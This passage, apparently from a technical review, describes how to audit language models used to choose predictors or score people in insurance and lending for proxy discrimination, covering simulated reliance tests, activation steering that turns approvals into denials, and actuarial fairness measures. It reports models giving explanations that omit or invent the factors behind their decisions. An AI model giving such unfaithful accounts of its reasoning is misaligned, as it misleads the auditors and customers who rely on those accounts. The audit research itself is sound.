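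Suppression of this kind would explain why a language model can treat applicants equally and still write code that uses race. Training that discourages unequal decisions does not necessarily change which columns the model picks as predictors. The evidence is indirect, because no study has run both tests on the same models. Tripathy and Buckmann used smaller or older Gemma, Llama and Qwen models than those in Bui and colleagues' main comparison.

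The other explanations are still hypotheses. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have learned links between names and money from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. They also suggest that a gender field may have more influence when the prompt contains little else. Rozado adds that developers increasingly train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on a bias, and that hidden instructions in commercial products may affect the results.

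Newer models may behave differently. GPT-4o had seven significant differences in the claims study and GPT-5 had one, but the two models differ in many ways, so this is not a clean test of whether newer models do better. The newest model Bui and colleagues tested was GPT-5 Mini, and they did not test models that reason at length before answering. Basu and Chakraborty included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are more recent but still older than the leading models of late 2026. An insurer that uses a current model would need to rerun these tests with its own prompts and list of columns.

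## Measuring whether reliance on a predictor is supported by evidence

Many of the tests described so far change one detail about a person and record whether the language model's decision changes. A different decision is hard to defend if the detail is a race label, but it may reflect sound inference if the detail is a postcode or an occupation, because these can help predict risk.

In the area example, living in Z added 40 to everyone's expected cost, so a model that raises a customer's price by 40 for moving into Z has responded correctly. A test that only records whether the price changed would flag this correct increase along with an excessive increase of 100, and would pass a model that wrongly left the price unchanged.

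An auditor therefore needs two numbers, the reliance and the evidence reference. Reliance is how far a model's output moves when one predictor changes and everything else stays fixed. The evidence reference is the reliance that the available data would support, which the auditor computes separately. The difference between them is called an excess if reliance is higher than the reference and a shortfall if it is lower.

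### An audit with a known answer

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, ran an audit of this kind on four language models, mostly in August 2026. They simulated the data, so they knew exactly what each field predicted. The models had to choose which of two patients a hospital should treat first.

1. Each simulated patient belongs to one of two hidden groups and, in the main version, has twelve numeric fields. Eight of them always affect the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values shift with the group. The researchers set how much the proxies add to risk, starting at nothing. The group itself has no effect on risk and never appears in the prompt.
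2. The language model reads 80 example patients with their risk scores, then two new patients, and must answer 1 or 2. There are 99 pairs. The model sees each pair in both orders, so that a general preference for the first patient cancels out.
3. One patient in each pair is the target. The researchers give the target the proxy values that this patient would have in one group, then those for the other group. The target's other eight fields and the second patient stay the same.
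4. Reliance is the average change in how often the model picks the target:

reliance = 100 × average over pairs of (c₁ − c₀).

Here c₁ is the share of the two orders in which the model picks the target with the first group's proxy values, and c₀ is the share with the other group's values. If the model picks the target in both orders with the first group's values but in only one order with the other group's, the pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 40 of the 99 pairs changed this way and the rest did not change, reliance would be about 20 percentage points.

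The researchers then made the same swaps for two evidence references. The first is the true rule, which always picks the patient with the higher true risk. The second is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples, which shows what choices those examples can support. The regression starts by assuming that each coefficient is probably near zero, updates on the risk scores, and picks the patient with the higher predicted risk.

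The regression has no information about which fields are useless, but the linear form of the relationship and the noise level of the scores are built into it. The language models had to work out both, so the regression is a demanding standard for them, though an analyst could meet it with a few lines of code.

### Reliance barely followed the evidence

The table gives reliance in percentage points for proxies with neutral, medical-sounding names. In the last row, the proxies account for about a third of the variation in true risk.

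| What the proxies add to risk | True rule | Regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| A little | 6.1 | 4.0 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| More | 17.2 | 13.1 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Most | 27.3 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 29.8 | 31.8 |

When the proxies predicted nothing, all four models still relied on them by 21 to 29 points. As the proxies became informative, the supported reliance rose to more than 20 points, but the models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points in the first row and 21 in the last, which would look like nearly the same result if we only counted changed decisions. Comparing them with the regression shows that all 24 points in the first row were excess, while the 21 in the last row were about right.

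Wu and Xiao summarize this with a slope, the increase in a model's reliance for each one-point increase in the regression's. A slope of 1 would match the regression. The pooled slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so when the evidence supported ten more points of reliance, the models' reliance rose by about half a point. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers vary from run to run, so they later measured it again with two answers per prompt and found a slope of 0.28, with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.53.

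The models also relied on useless proxies when the prompt contained no examples, by about 20 to 23 points with twelve fields. But that prompt included an instruction that higher values indicate greater severity, so the models may just have been following it. The version with 80 examples is the better test because it didn't specify a direction for the values.

The models were also bad at the task overall. With useless proxies and 80 examples, they ranked 30 to 38 percent of the pairs wrongly, compared with 2 percent for the regression. Their excess reliance on the proxies therefore looks like part of a general difficulty in learning weights from a table of numbers. Every useless field in this design was also linked to the group, so the results cannot show whether the models treat group-linked fields worse than other useless fields. They probably had no reason to, because names like "inflammation_composite"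 don't suggest a link to the group. Whatever the cause, one group of patients gets priority more often because the proxies shift with the group.

Reliance still has to be measured separately from accuracy. In a six-field version, Wu and Xiao kept the test patients the same and drew Sonnet's examples from two populations. Its error rates with the two sets were similar, at 27.3 and 25.8 percent, but its reliance was 10.1 points with the first set and −8.1 points with the second.

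### Ordered values and field names

One possible explanation is that language models treat a rising number as a sign of rising need. To test this, the researchers divided each proxy into quarters and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

| Language model | Reliance with ordered levels | With arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
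|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |

All four models relied more on ordered levels, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Order is only part of the explanation, because Sonnet's reliance, which was 21.2 points with exact numbers, fell more when the researchers grouped the numbers into levels than when they replaced the levels with codes.

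Insurers and lenders use many ordered fields that differ between groups, such as deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers. Wu and Xiao suggest checking these fields first. A firm can replace the band labels with arbitrary codes and see whether reliance falls, which takes little effort and requires no retraining.

Field names also had a large effect. The researchers kept the numbers but gave the proxies social names, such as "community_health_index" and "occupation_exposure_score". Without examples, this lowered every model's reliance on useless proxies. The drop ranged from 6.6 points for DeepSeek to 20.7 for Sonnet, with Qwen at 9.1 and GPT at 15.2. Some of the drop may come from the meaning of the names rather than from caution about fields that suggest social background. A higher community health index suggests a healthier patient, which contradicts the instruction that higher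 values are worse.

Sonnet's initial lack of reliance on the socially named fields may have been caution, but its reliance rose from −1.0 to 18.6 points once it was given 80 examples, even though the fields still predicted nothing. Its reliance was still 15.7 points when the researchers built the examples so that each proxy had exactly zero correlation with the risk score.

The proxies' names could also change whether a model relied on them too much or too little. When the proxies did predict risk and the prompt contained no examples, Sonnet's reliance on them exceeded the true rule's by 7.1 points with neutral names and fell short of it by 10.6 points with social names.

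### Real hospital records

In another test, based on the records of 43,355 US hospital patients, Wu and Xiao had Sonnet choose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The researchers fitted a risk rule to nine fields, such as the number of earlier emergency visits. The rule gave no weight to two other fields, the payer (who covers the bill) and the source of admission. The prompt never mentioned race. The researchers used it only to swap the target patient's payer and admission source for values that a similar patient of the other race, Black or white, might have.

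Over 1,200 pairs, the swap changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points on average, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.9. But the swap gave only 379 of the 1,200 targets a different payer or admission source, and it left the payer indicator unchanged for 1,158. The average is therefore weak evidence of how Sonnet would respond to a real difference in payer.

The researchers therefore changed the payer directly, from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They also changed the true risk rule so that being on Medicaid did predict readmission. This rule supported a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3, almost 30 points more.

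This result should make firms wary of assuming that unordered categories are safe. The simulation used meaningless two-letter codes, whereas "Medicaid" suggests poverty and poor health to anyone who has read about American healthcare. The two hospital tests differ in several ways, so the payer result does not explain why the earlier average was close to zero. It does show that Sonnet can give the field far too much weight.

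### What the design leaves open

In the simulation, group membership had no effect of its own on risk. In insurance it often does, or at least it predicts costs that the other fields don't. A regression without the protected attribute is then a flawed reference. In the area example, such a regression would assign the full 100 to area Z, including the 60 that comes from group membership, so a language model that added 100 for Z would show no excess. An auditor who has the data should therefore also compute the reference with the protected attribute included.

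The study also covers a narrow set of conditions. Wu and Xiao used one set of social names and tested only one model on real records. Their requests to Sonnet passed through software that added a system message they could not read. The models had to learn from numbers in a prompt, while a current coding agent would probably run the regression. The figures are most relevant to a firm that lets a language model score or rank people directly. They do not measure how models choose predictors, though the same comparison with evidence can be made there.

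### Models that look fair from outside

A model can rely on race with one prompt and not at all with another, and the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann suggests why. The paired applications differed only in the name, so the evidence supported no difference in decisions. Gemma 3 12B came very close to that, deciding 22 of the 1,500 pairs differently, 12 in favour of the white-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name. Yet, as described earlier, its internal layers still differed between the two groups, and the researchers could turn approvals into denials by magnifying that difference.

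That difference was largest in the late layers, but magnifying it there had little effect on decisions. It could have been meaningless numerical build-up or information that the model no longer used by that stage. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from layer 46 of 48 and added it at layer 24, where such changes still affected decisions. At a strength of 10, all 32 approvals in the test became denials. Using the difference from layer 24 itself, it had taken a strength of 40 to reverse nearly all of them.

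This suggests that the late layers still hold information that could affect a decision. But the strengths are not directly comparable. The difference is much larger at layer 46, so ten times that difference may be a bigger push than 40 times the difference at layer 24. The control with names from the same racial group has a similar weakness, because those differences were smaller. Pushing equally hard in a random direction would be a better control.

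The researchers also found that rewording the prompt, without any instruction to discriminate by race, or retraining a tiny part of the model could create a gap in approvals. A finding of no gap therefore applies only to the prompt and model version tested, and the firm has to repeat the test when either changes.

Tripathy and Buckmann recommend examining a model's internals as well as its decisions. This requires access to the model's weights, which firms that use GPT or Claude over the internet do not have. Internal tests are also harder to interpret. They can show what could change a decision but not how much it matters in normal use, and there is no evidence-based reference to compare their results with. An intervention that worked in Gemma made Llama 3.1 8B's output incoherent. A standard tool for identifying internal features found none related to race in Gemma, even though the interventions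 had worked, so finding none with that tool alone would be weak evidence that a model does not use race.

### Auditing a choice of predictors

An insurer that asks a language model to choose predictors can adapt these ideas by combining steps that researchers have tested separately. The auditor counts how often the model picks a predictor, rather than how often it picks a patient.

The auditor starts by holding constant everything not under test: the list of candidate predictors, their descriptions, the model version, and the number of predictors the model must choose. The number matters because renaming the fields can also change how many a model picks, and any given predictor is more likely to appear on a longer list. Memar and colleagues kept the number equal for this reason. The version matters because hosted models can change. When Wu and Xiao sent Sonnet identical prompts in August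 and October, it gave the same answer about 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for two sets of answers collected within October.

The next step is to repeat the request, perhaps 100 times, with the candidate predictors in a different order each time, because a single answer can be close to arbitrary. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly chose five survey variables as the best predictors of a person's answer to another question. The smallest models chose even their most consistent variable in only about 15 percent of runs. Llama 3.3 70B's choices were much more stable.

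Stable answers can still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked each to pick the top 20 from a set of borderline genes. Each model repeated its own list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference from a standard statistical program exactly. GPT-5.2's had an overlap of 0.14, on a scale where 1 is identical, and Claude's had none. Claude also failed the simplest task, listing the genes below a stated threshold, so it may have mishandled the table. In another test it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, so an auditor should check that every chosen predictor is in the dataset.

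Riasat also compared two prompts that asked for a top 20 from the same genes, one emphasizing statistical significance and the other effect size. Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08. Some of that change may be correct, because the criteria differ. An auditor should still spread the runs over several wordings, since a small shift in emphasis can replace most of a list.

The auditor then runs the same requests without the descriptions and with anonymous labels instead of names. One set of labels is not enough. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict outcomes from simulated numbers, and changed the input names from labels like "X0" to labels like "First_Variable". In one setting, this changed the average error by 82 percent, although both sets of labels are meaningless. The model was small and is now old, but using a second set of labels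 takes little extra work.

Auditors can include nonsense fields as a baseline. A favourite colour, like the one in the study of generated code, tests whether the model rejects any field at all. This test is easy because the name shows that the field is irrelevant. A harder test uses a field with a plausible name but random values, such as a "district risk code" that the auditor assigns by lottery. If the model repeatedly chooses that field, a plausible name is evidently enough to get a field into the score.

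To build the evidence reference, the auditor draws 100 random samples of policies, with replacement, from the insurer's own records. The auditor then runs a conventional method such as the lasso on each sample, making it keep the same number of predictors as the language model. A predictor's reference rate is the share of samples in which the method keeps it. If the insurer has data on the protected attribute, the auditor should repeat this with the attribute in the regression. The excess is the language model's selection rate minus the reference rate, and the auditor should report it with an interval for every candidate, including those the model rarely chose. With 40 candidates, about two 95 percent intervals will exclude zero by chance, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.

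### An invented case

Suppose an insurer has ten candidate predictors and asks a language model to choose three. With the real names, the model picks postcode in 90 of 100 runs. With anonymous labels it picks the same column in 30 of 100, which is what random choice would give. The difference is 60 percentage points, and the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives its uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.055,

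95% interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.055, or about 49 to 71 points.

A predictor's name clearly affects whether the model chooses it, but this does not make the choice a mistake, because the name may contain accurate information about the predictor. An actuary who saw only "Field 4" would also have to guess. In tests by Memar and colleagues on Parkinson's disease data, the predictors that Qwen2.5-7B chose explained 71 percent of the variation in the outcome when the model saw the original names and 30 percent when it saw anonymous labels.

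The reference rate determines whether the insurer has a problem. The table gives three possible results for the same language model, which picks postcode in 90 of 100 runs.

| How often the conventional method keeps postcode | Excess (95% interval) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 88 of 100 samples, with or without the protected attribute | 2 points (−7 to 11) | The records support the choice |
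| 35 of 100, with or without it | 55 points (44 to 66) | The model picks postcode far more often than the records support |
| 88 of 100 without it, 40 of 100 with it | 2 points, then 50 (39 to 61) | The records support postcode largely because it carries information about the group |

In the third case, the resulting score could discriminate by proxy even though the language model did only what the lasso would also do. A comparison that left out the protected attribute would have found no problem.

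These intervals reflect only the random variation across repeated runs and samples, not the effect of prompts the auditor never tried. Drawing more samples from the same records narrows the intervals without adding information about customers.

How often the language model selects a predictor also differs from how much weight that predictor gets in the price. If the insurer fits the final weights to plenty of claims data, postcode will probably get a multiplier close to 1 when the evidence doesn't support using it. Selecting postcode too often is more serious when the language model also supplies the weights, or when postcode replaces a better predictor such as annual mileage. The audit therefore identifies which predictors need attention, but tests on the finished prices are needed to measure how much they matter.

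### Why the model's explanation is not enough

The insurer could also ask the language model why it chose postcode. The model would probably give a sensible answer about traffic, theft and street parking, but it could give the same answer whether or not the insurer's records supported it. As described earlier, GPT-4o invented biological reasons for its ratings of genes whose names were random strings.

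Explanations can also leave out what changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in loan, job and university applications and checked whether the models' written reasoning cited it. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent of its responses cited religion. Given two otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues describe such factors as candidates for further audit, not findings of discrimination, because some may be legitimate.

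Language models can even be wrong about whether an input raises or lowers their own predictions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open-weight models whether each input to a financial prediction had a positive, neutral or negative effect. They then measured each input's effect on the models' predictions using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. On average, the stated direction matched the measured one for 25 to 57 percent of inputs, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing would match 33 percent. The researchers suspect the models were responding to words like "profit" in the inputs' names. Larger models may do better.

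Language models are also unreliable at explaining risk scores they did not produce. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted two conventional models of loan default to 39,239 consumer loans and asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash which inputs mattered most. The language models' rankings generally agreed poorly with the measured rankings. When the prompt included the measured ranking, they almost always reproduced its top inputs correctly. An insurer that wants a written explanation can therefore measure each predictor's importance first and have the language model put the result into words.

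## Testing and correcting the finished score

Tests on the finished score work the same way whether a person, a fitting procedure or a language model chose the predictors. Most need each customer's protected attribute, and several also need claims records.

### Adding the protected attribute to the model

The coefficient-shift test fits the same regression twice, once without the protected attribute and once with it:

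outcome = a + φ·W + γ·X,

outcome = a′ + φ′·W + γ′·X + κ·A.

W is the suspect predictor, X is the set of accepted risk factors, and A is the protected attribute. If the coefficient on W changes when A is added to the regression, it had included part of A's effect. In the area example, a regression of claim costs on area alone gives Z a coefficient of 100. Adding group membership lowers it to 40, a 60 percent drop.

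In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) trace this logic to two US regulators. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission used it to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores stand in for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in models of car insurance claims. Colorado's 2023 draft testing rule for life insurance applies it to approval decisions and premium rates. Under the draft, a shift in the coefficient of any non-traditional variable is evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

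An auditor who has claims data should run the test on claims rather than prices, because a test on prices can miss proxy effects. A price that an insurer calculates without the protected attribute depends only on the other predictors, so if the regression contains all of them in the right form, adding the protected attribute changes nothing. In the area example, the unaware price is 120, plus 100 for living in Z. Adding group membership leaves the coefficient on Z at 100, so the test misses the proxy effect, which accounts for 60 of the 100. If the coefficient does shift in a regression on such prices, the regression has left out some inputs or combined them incorrectly.

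Huang and Hooker found a separate problem in how auditors decide whether a shift could be due to chance. The usual method treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both come from the same customers and the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The correct formula allows for this:

variance of the shift = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′).

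Huang and Hooker tested the 2017 premiums of 34 Illinois car insurers in 923 zip codes. All the quotes were for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The suspected predictor was the average loss per insured vehicle in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of the residents were non-white. With the usual formula for standard errors, none of the 34 shifts was significant. The corrected standard errors were 92 percent smaller on average, and all 34 shifts became significant. Sixteen were also larger than 10 percent, the threshold Huang and Hooker had set for a meaningful shift.

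These shifts are weak evidence about how any of the insurers uses local losses. The regressions had very few inputs and explained, on average, only 44 percent of the variation in prices, so a shift may reflect territorial factors they left out.

### Predicting the protected attribute

A reconstruction test trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the insurer's other fields. As with embeddings, accurate predictions show that the score could discriminate by proxy, but not whether it does or by how much.

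Averages across all customers can hide a revealing value that few people have. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for the value or range of a predictor in which the protected group is most concentrated. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, flags the predictor if the group's share there reaches

T = B·π / (1 − π + B·π).

Here π is the group's share of all customers, and B is the strength of evidence the firm requires. At B = 3, a value counts as revealing if it is at least three times as common inside the group as outside it. Fixing B instead of T applies the same standard to small and large groups. In the area example, 80 percent of group A lives in Z and 20 percent of everyone else does, so living in Z is evidence of strength 4. The test would flag area at B = 3 but not at B = 19, the level Sharma uses in simulations.

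One simulated predictor had a correlation of only 0.02 with group membership, but in a narrow range of its values 78 percent of people belonged to the group, compared with 20 percent overall. In a public income dataset, being from the United States was more informative, by an average measure of association, about whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander than being from China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test flagged those three countries instead.

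The firm still has to choose B, and Sharma suggests using predictors that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would also carry over any mistakes the reviewers made. The test examines one predictor at a time, so it can miss a combination of fields that reveals the group. It also ignores prices and claims, so area Z gets the same result whether the surcharge for living there is 0, 40 or 100.

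### Comparing customers with the same accepted risk

Conditional parity requires that customers with the same accepted risk factors pay the same on average, whatever their group. To test this, the auditor regresses the price, or its logarithm, on those factors and the protected attribute. If the regression uses the logarithm, a coefficient of β on the attribute means that group members pay e^β times as much as comparable customers outside the group.

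Colorado's draft rule first checks whether this difference is statistically significant, then whether it exceeds 5 percent of the average premium (or 5 percentage points for approvals). An insurer with little data can pass the first check because the estimate is too uncertain. Huang and Hooker instead put the burden of proof on the insurer, which passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. It fails only if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, and otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

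All 34 Illinois insurers failed the test. Their premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly non-white zip codes than in white ones with similar average losses. To pass, an insurer had to keep the difference below $18.51, which is 5 percent of the average premium, and the ratio of premiums between 0.80 and 1.25. Seventeen would have passed on the ratio limit alone, so the result depends heavily on the limits chosen. The regressions controlled only for average local losses and for being in Chicago. The insurance industry has objected that average losses are a poor substitute for each insurer's own risk model.

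The result also depends on which risk factors the auditor accepts. In the area example, the unaware price passes if area is an accepted factor, because the two groups pay the same within each area. If area is not accepted, the auditor compares the groups' average prices, which are 200 for group A and 140 for the others.

### Measuring the proxy part of a price

Lindholm and colleagues compare the insurer's prices with the closest set of prices that has no proxy discrimination. Those comparison prices must have the form

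c + Σ_d v_d · μ(x, d),

where μ(x, d) is the expected cost of a customer with predictors x in group d. The constant c and the weights v_d are the same for everyone, and the weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. The measure is the share of price variation that the closest such prices leave unexplained:

PD = Var(price − closest price) / Var(price).

PD is 0 if there is no proxy discrimination and can rise to 1. In the area example, the unaware price differs by 100 between the areas, and the closest allowed prices differ by 40. That leaves 60, so PD = 60²/100² = 0.36.

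An auditor should remove loadings for expenses and profit from prices before using this measure, because a loading can raise PD even when it is the same percentage for everyone. In the area example, adding 20 percent to both discrimination-free prices makes them 228 and 180 and raises PD from 0 to about 0.03. The 2024 preprint states that rescaling prices does not affect the measure, but one of its examples contradicts this.

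Lindholm and colleagues tested PD on a motor portfolio of 41,608 claims from an insurer that records customers' ethnicity but does not use it for pricing. PD for the unaware price was 0.0028. To judge whether that is small, they raised the expected claims of the ethnic group with the highest claim rate by about 5.5 percent, and PD roughly doubled. They concluded that values of this size can matter in practice. The effect was concentrated among young drivers in that group. For some of them, it raised predicted claims by as much as 0.06 a year, compared with an average of 0.36 for the whole group.

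The same method can attribute PD to individual predictors, either by how much of the unexplained variation a predictor accounts for alone or by how much would disappear if its effect were averaged out. The two rankings differed because the predictors interact. In the first ranking, the largest contributor was a field whose name the insurer kept confidential. Its most common value applied to 61 percent of the high-claim group and 82 to 86 percent of the others. Mahony reports in an article for City St George's, University of London, that some variables reduced proxy discrimination, so deleting a predictor could make it worse.

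Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, a paper from the same university, split the price difference between two customer profiles into a direct part and a proxy part. They write the unaware price as a function in which the predictors appear twice:

ν(x, x′) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d | x′).

The direct effect comes from changing x, which alters the expected cost within each group, and the proxy effect comes from changing x′, which alters only the implied guess about the customer's group. Moving into Z raises the unaware price by 100, of which 40 is direct and 60 is proxy. When effects multiply, the split can depend on whether x or x′ changes first, so the method changes both together in many small steps and adds up the contributions.

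The researchers tried this on European insurance data covering 172,559 policyholders, with gender as the protected attribute. The eleven rating factors predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.62, a little better than guessing. For 1,000 policyholders, they changed one factor at a time and split the resulting change in price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. The median direct effect was 9.6 percent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 percent. A reconstruction test alone would have shown that the factors carry some information about gender, but not that this information hardly affected prices.

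The result for age was similar in a public motor insurance dataset. Women's expected claims were about 33 percent lower than those of otherwise similar men, but age was only weakly related to gender, so age had a small proxy effect. When Abootalebi and colleagues reassigned gender so that it depended about ten times as strongly on age, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about ethnicity or other portfolios.

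*A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026), published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, measures these effects in dollars. It subtracts each customer's discrimination-free price from the unaware price to get the customer's "proxy vulnerability", then uses a decision tree to find the types of customer for whom it is largest.

One study used data on about 768,000 vehicles in Québec and treated a low credit score as the protected attribute, because credit scores are correlated with race, gender and income. Proxy vulnerability was close to zero on average but very uneven. The two most affected segments were drivers with less than five years' experience and no property insurance. In the worse of the two, the median overcharge was 70 Canadian dollars, compared with average losses of 540 dollars. Most other customers would have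 received small discounts.

The toolbox also subtracts a reference price from the price the insurer charges, which gives the "commercial loading". A high loading shows where to investigate but does not prove unfairness, because it can have innocent causes, such as a discount that only other customers receive. The insurer's tariff was confidential, so Côté and colleagues tested a modified version, and their results do not show whether the real tariff was fair.

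### Which tests detect an unsupported weight

The table applies each test to the earlier example of an unsupported surcharge. Every customer in that example has an expected cost of 150, but the language model's weights produce prices of 180 in Z and 120 elsewhere.

| Test | Result | Detects the surcharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient shift, using claim costs | Z has a coefficient of 0 with and without group membership | No |
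| Coefficient shift, using prices | Z has a coefficient of 60 both times | No |
| Reconstruction | Z reveals group membership, whatever the surcharge | No, but it flags the predictor |
| Conditional parity, area accepted | No difference within each area | No |
| Conditional parity, area not accepted | Group A pays 36 more on average | Yes |
| Lindholm and colleagues' measure | PD is 1, the maximum | Yes |
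| Direct and proxy effects on the unaware price | Both are 0 | No |
| Proxy vulnerability | 0 in both areas | No |
| Commercial loading over the discrimination-free price | 30 in Z and −30 elsewhere | Yes |

Proxy vulnerability and the split into direct and proxy effects miss the surcharge because they use the price that the insurer's data would produce, not the price the insurer charges. The coefficient-shift test uses either claims or prices but never compares them. The simplest remedy is to compare the language model's weight, here 60, with the weight from the claims regression, here 0.

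Lindholm and colleagues' measure also rises when a predictor that should have some weight gets too much. In one of their examples, the unaware price rises by 2 for each unit of a predictor, of which 1 is a proxy effect, and PD is 0.25. If the price rises by 3 per unit instead, PD is 0.44, although the extra weight does not make the price more accurate. The measure does not penalize too little weight, because a flat price cannot discriminate by proxy.

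PD can be just as high for a predictor with no link to a protected group, so after measuring PD, an auditor can run a reconstruction test on the predictor.

PD and the commercial loading both need reliable estimates of expected cost, which a firm will not have if it asked a language model for weights because it had few claims. The firm can still compare what the groups pay without treating the suspect predictor as accepted, but it cannot tell from that comparison whether a surcharge is justified.

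### Testing without race data

Insurers and lenders often do not know their customers' race. US auditors commonly infer it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For race r, surname s and area g, the estimated probability is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s)·P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s)·P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the racial groups. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood contains 0.3 percent of all Black residents and 0.1 percent of all white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has an estimated probability of being Black of 0.5 × 0.003 / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 75 percent. A newer version, BIFSG, also uses the first name, and Colorado's draft rule relies on it. Both methods assume that names and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not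 true where relatives live near each other.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the newer version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the most probable race and matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and gender. Of those labelled Black, 74 percent were Black, but the method labelled 32 percent of all Black voters as white.

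Errors like these mix the groups together. Based on self-reported race, Black voters paid an average of $2.66 a month more than white voters. The group labelled Black included many white people with lower premiums, and the group labelled white included many Black people with higher ones. This mixing alone would have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71.

But the audit with inferred race produced a larger gap, not a smaller one:

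| Controls in the regression | Black–white gap, reported race | Black–white gap, inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each zip code, and they were still related to premiums after the controls. The method uses address, so it probably identifies Black residents as Black more often in mostly Black areas, where premiums also tend to be higher. Without controls, the error went the other way for Hispanic voters, giving a gap of $3.32 instead of $3.55. With all the controls, the results for Hispanic and Asian voters were close to those based on reported race.

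The distortion may be smaller with real customer prices, because the study assigned each voter the average premium for their zip code, which ties prices closely to address. But the results show that an auditor cannot assume that using inferred race will understate a gap.

The problem may be worst when a coefficient-shift test is applied to postcode, because the race label is partly derived from postcode and already contains some of the same information. Xin and colleagues also cite work by Kallus and colleagues showing that inferred labels alone generally give only a range of possible values for the true gap. An insurer could ask a random sample of customers to report their race voluntarily and check the inferred labels against their answers, although customers who answer may differ from those who do not.

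### Dropping or transforming a predictor

If the scorer's data do not support a predictor, removing it does not reduce accuracy. For other predictors, the loss depends on how much they overlap with the remaining ones. In the French motor data, the loss was negligible for area type but about 2 percent for the bonus-malus score. Since a dropped proxy's weight can shift to other predictors, the insurer should repeat the tests after refitting.

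Sharma proposes transforming the predictor instead. A second model adds a correction to each person's value:

adjusted value = original value + g(other predictors).

The function g is trained to reduce the largest concentration of the protected group in any range of values while keeping the corrections small. The protected attribute is needed only for training.

Sharma tested this on Californian census data, with education as one of the predictors of whether someone earns more than $50,000. The census category "some other race" made up about 12 percent of people overall but 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. Dropping education lowered the income model's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjustment reduced the group's highest share at any education level from 29 to 16 percent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that dropping education would have lost. A stronger adjustment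 reduced this share to 14 percent and kept about half of that accuracy. Adding enough random noise to reduce the share to 15 percent removed all the benefit of including education.

The design has a serious weakness: the income model receives both the adjusted value and the other predictors that determine the correction. A flexible model could learn to calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Some of the retained accuracy may therefore come from the group information that the adjustment was supposed to remove. Sharma's test would not detect this because it is run on the adjusted column alone. A reconstruction test on all the predictors together would be more informative, as would measuring the final prices.

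### Repricing and adjusting outputs

An insurer can keep all its predictors and charge the discrimination-free price. In the area example, this raises the typical (root-mean-square) difference between price and expected cost from 40 to 50, because the insurer loses the accuracy that came from guessing each customer's group.

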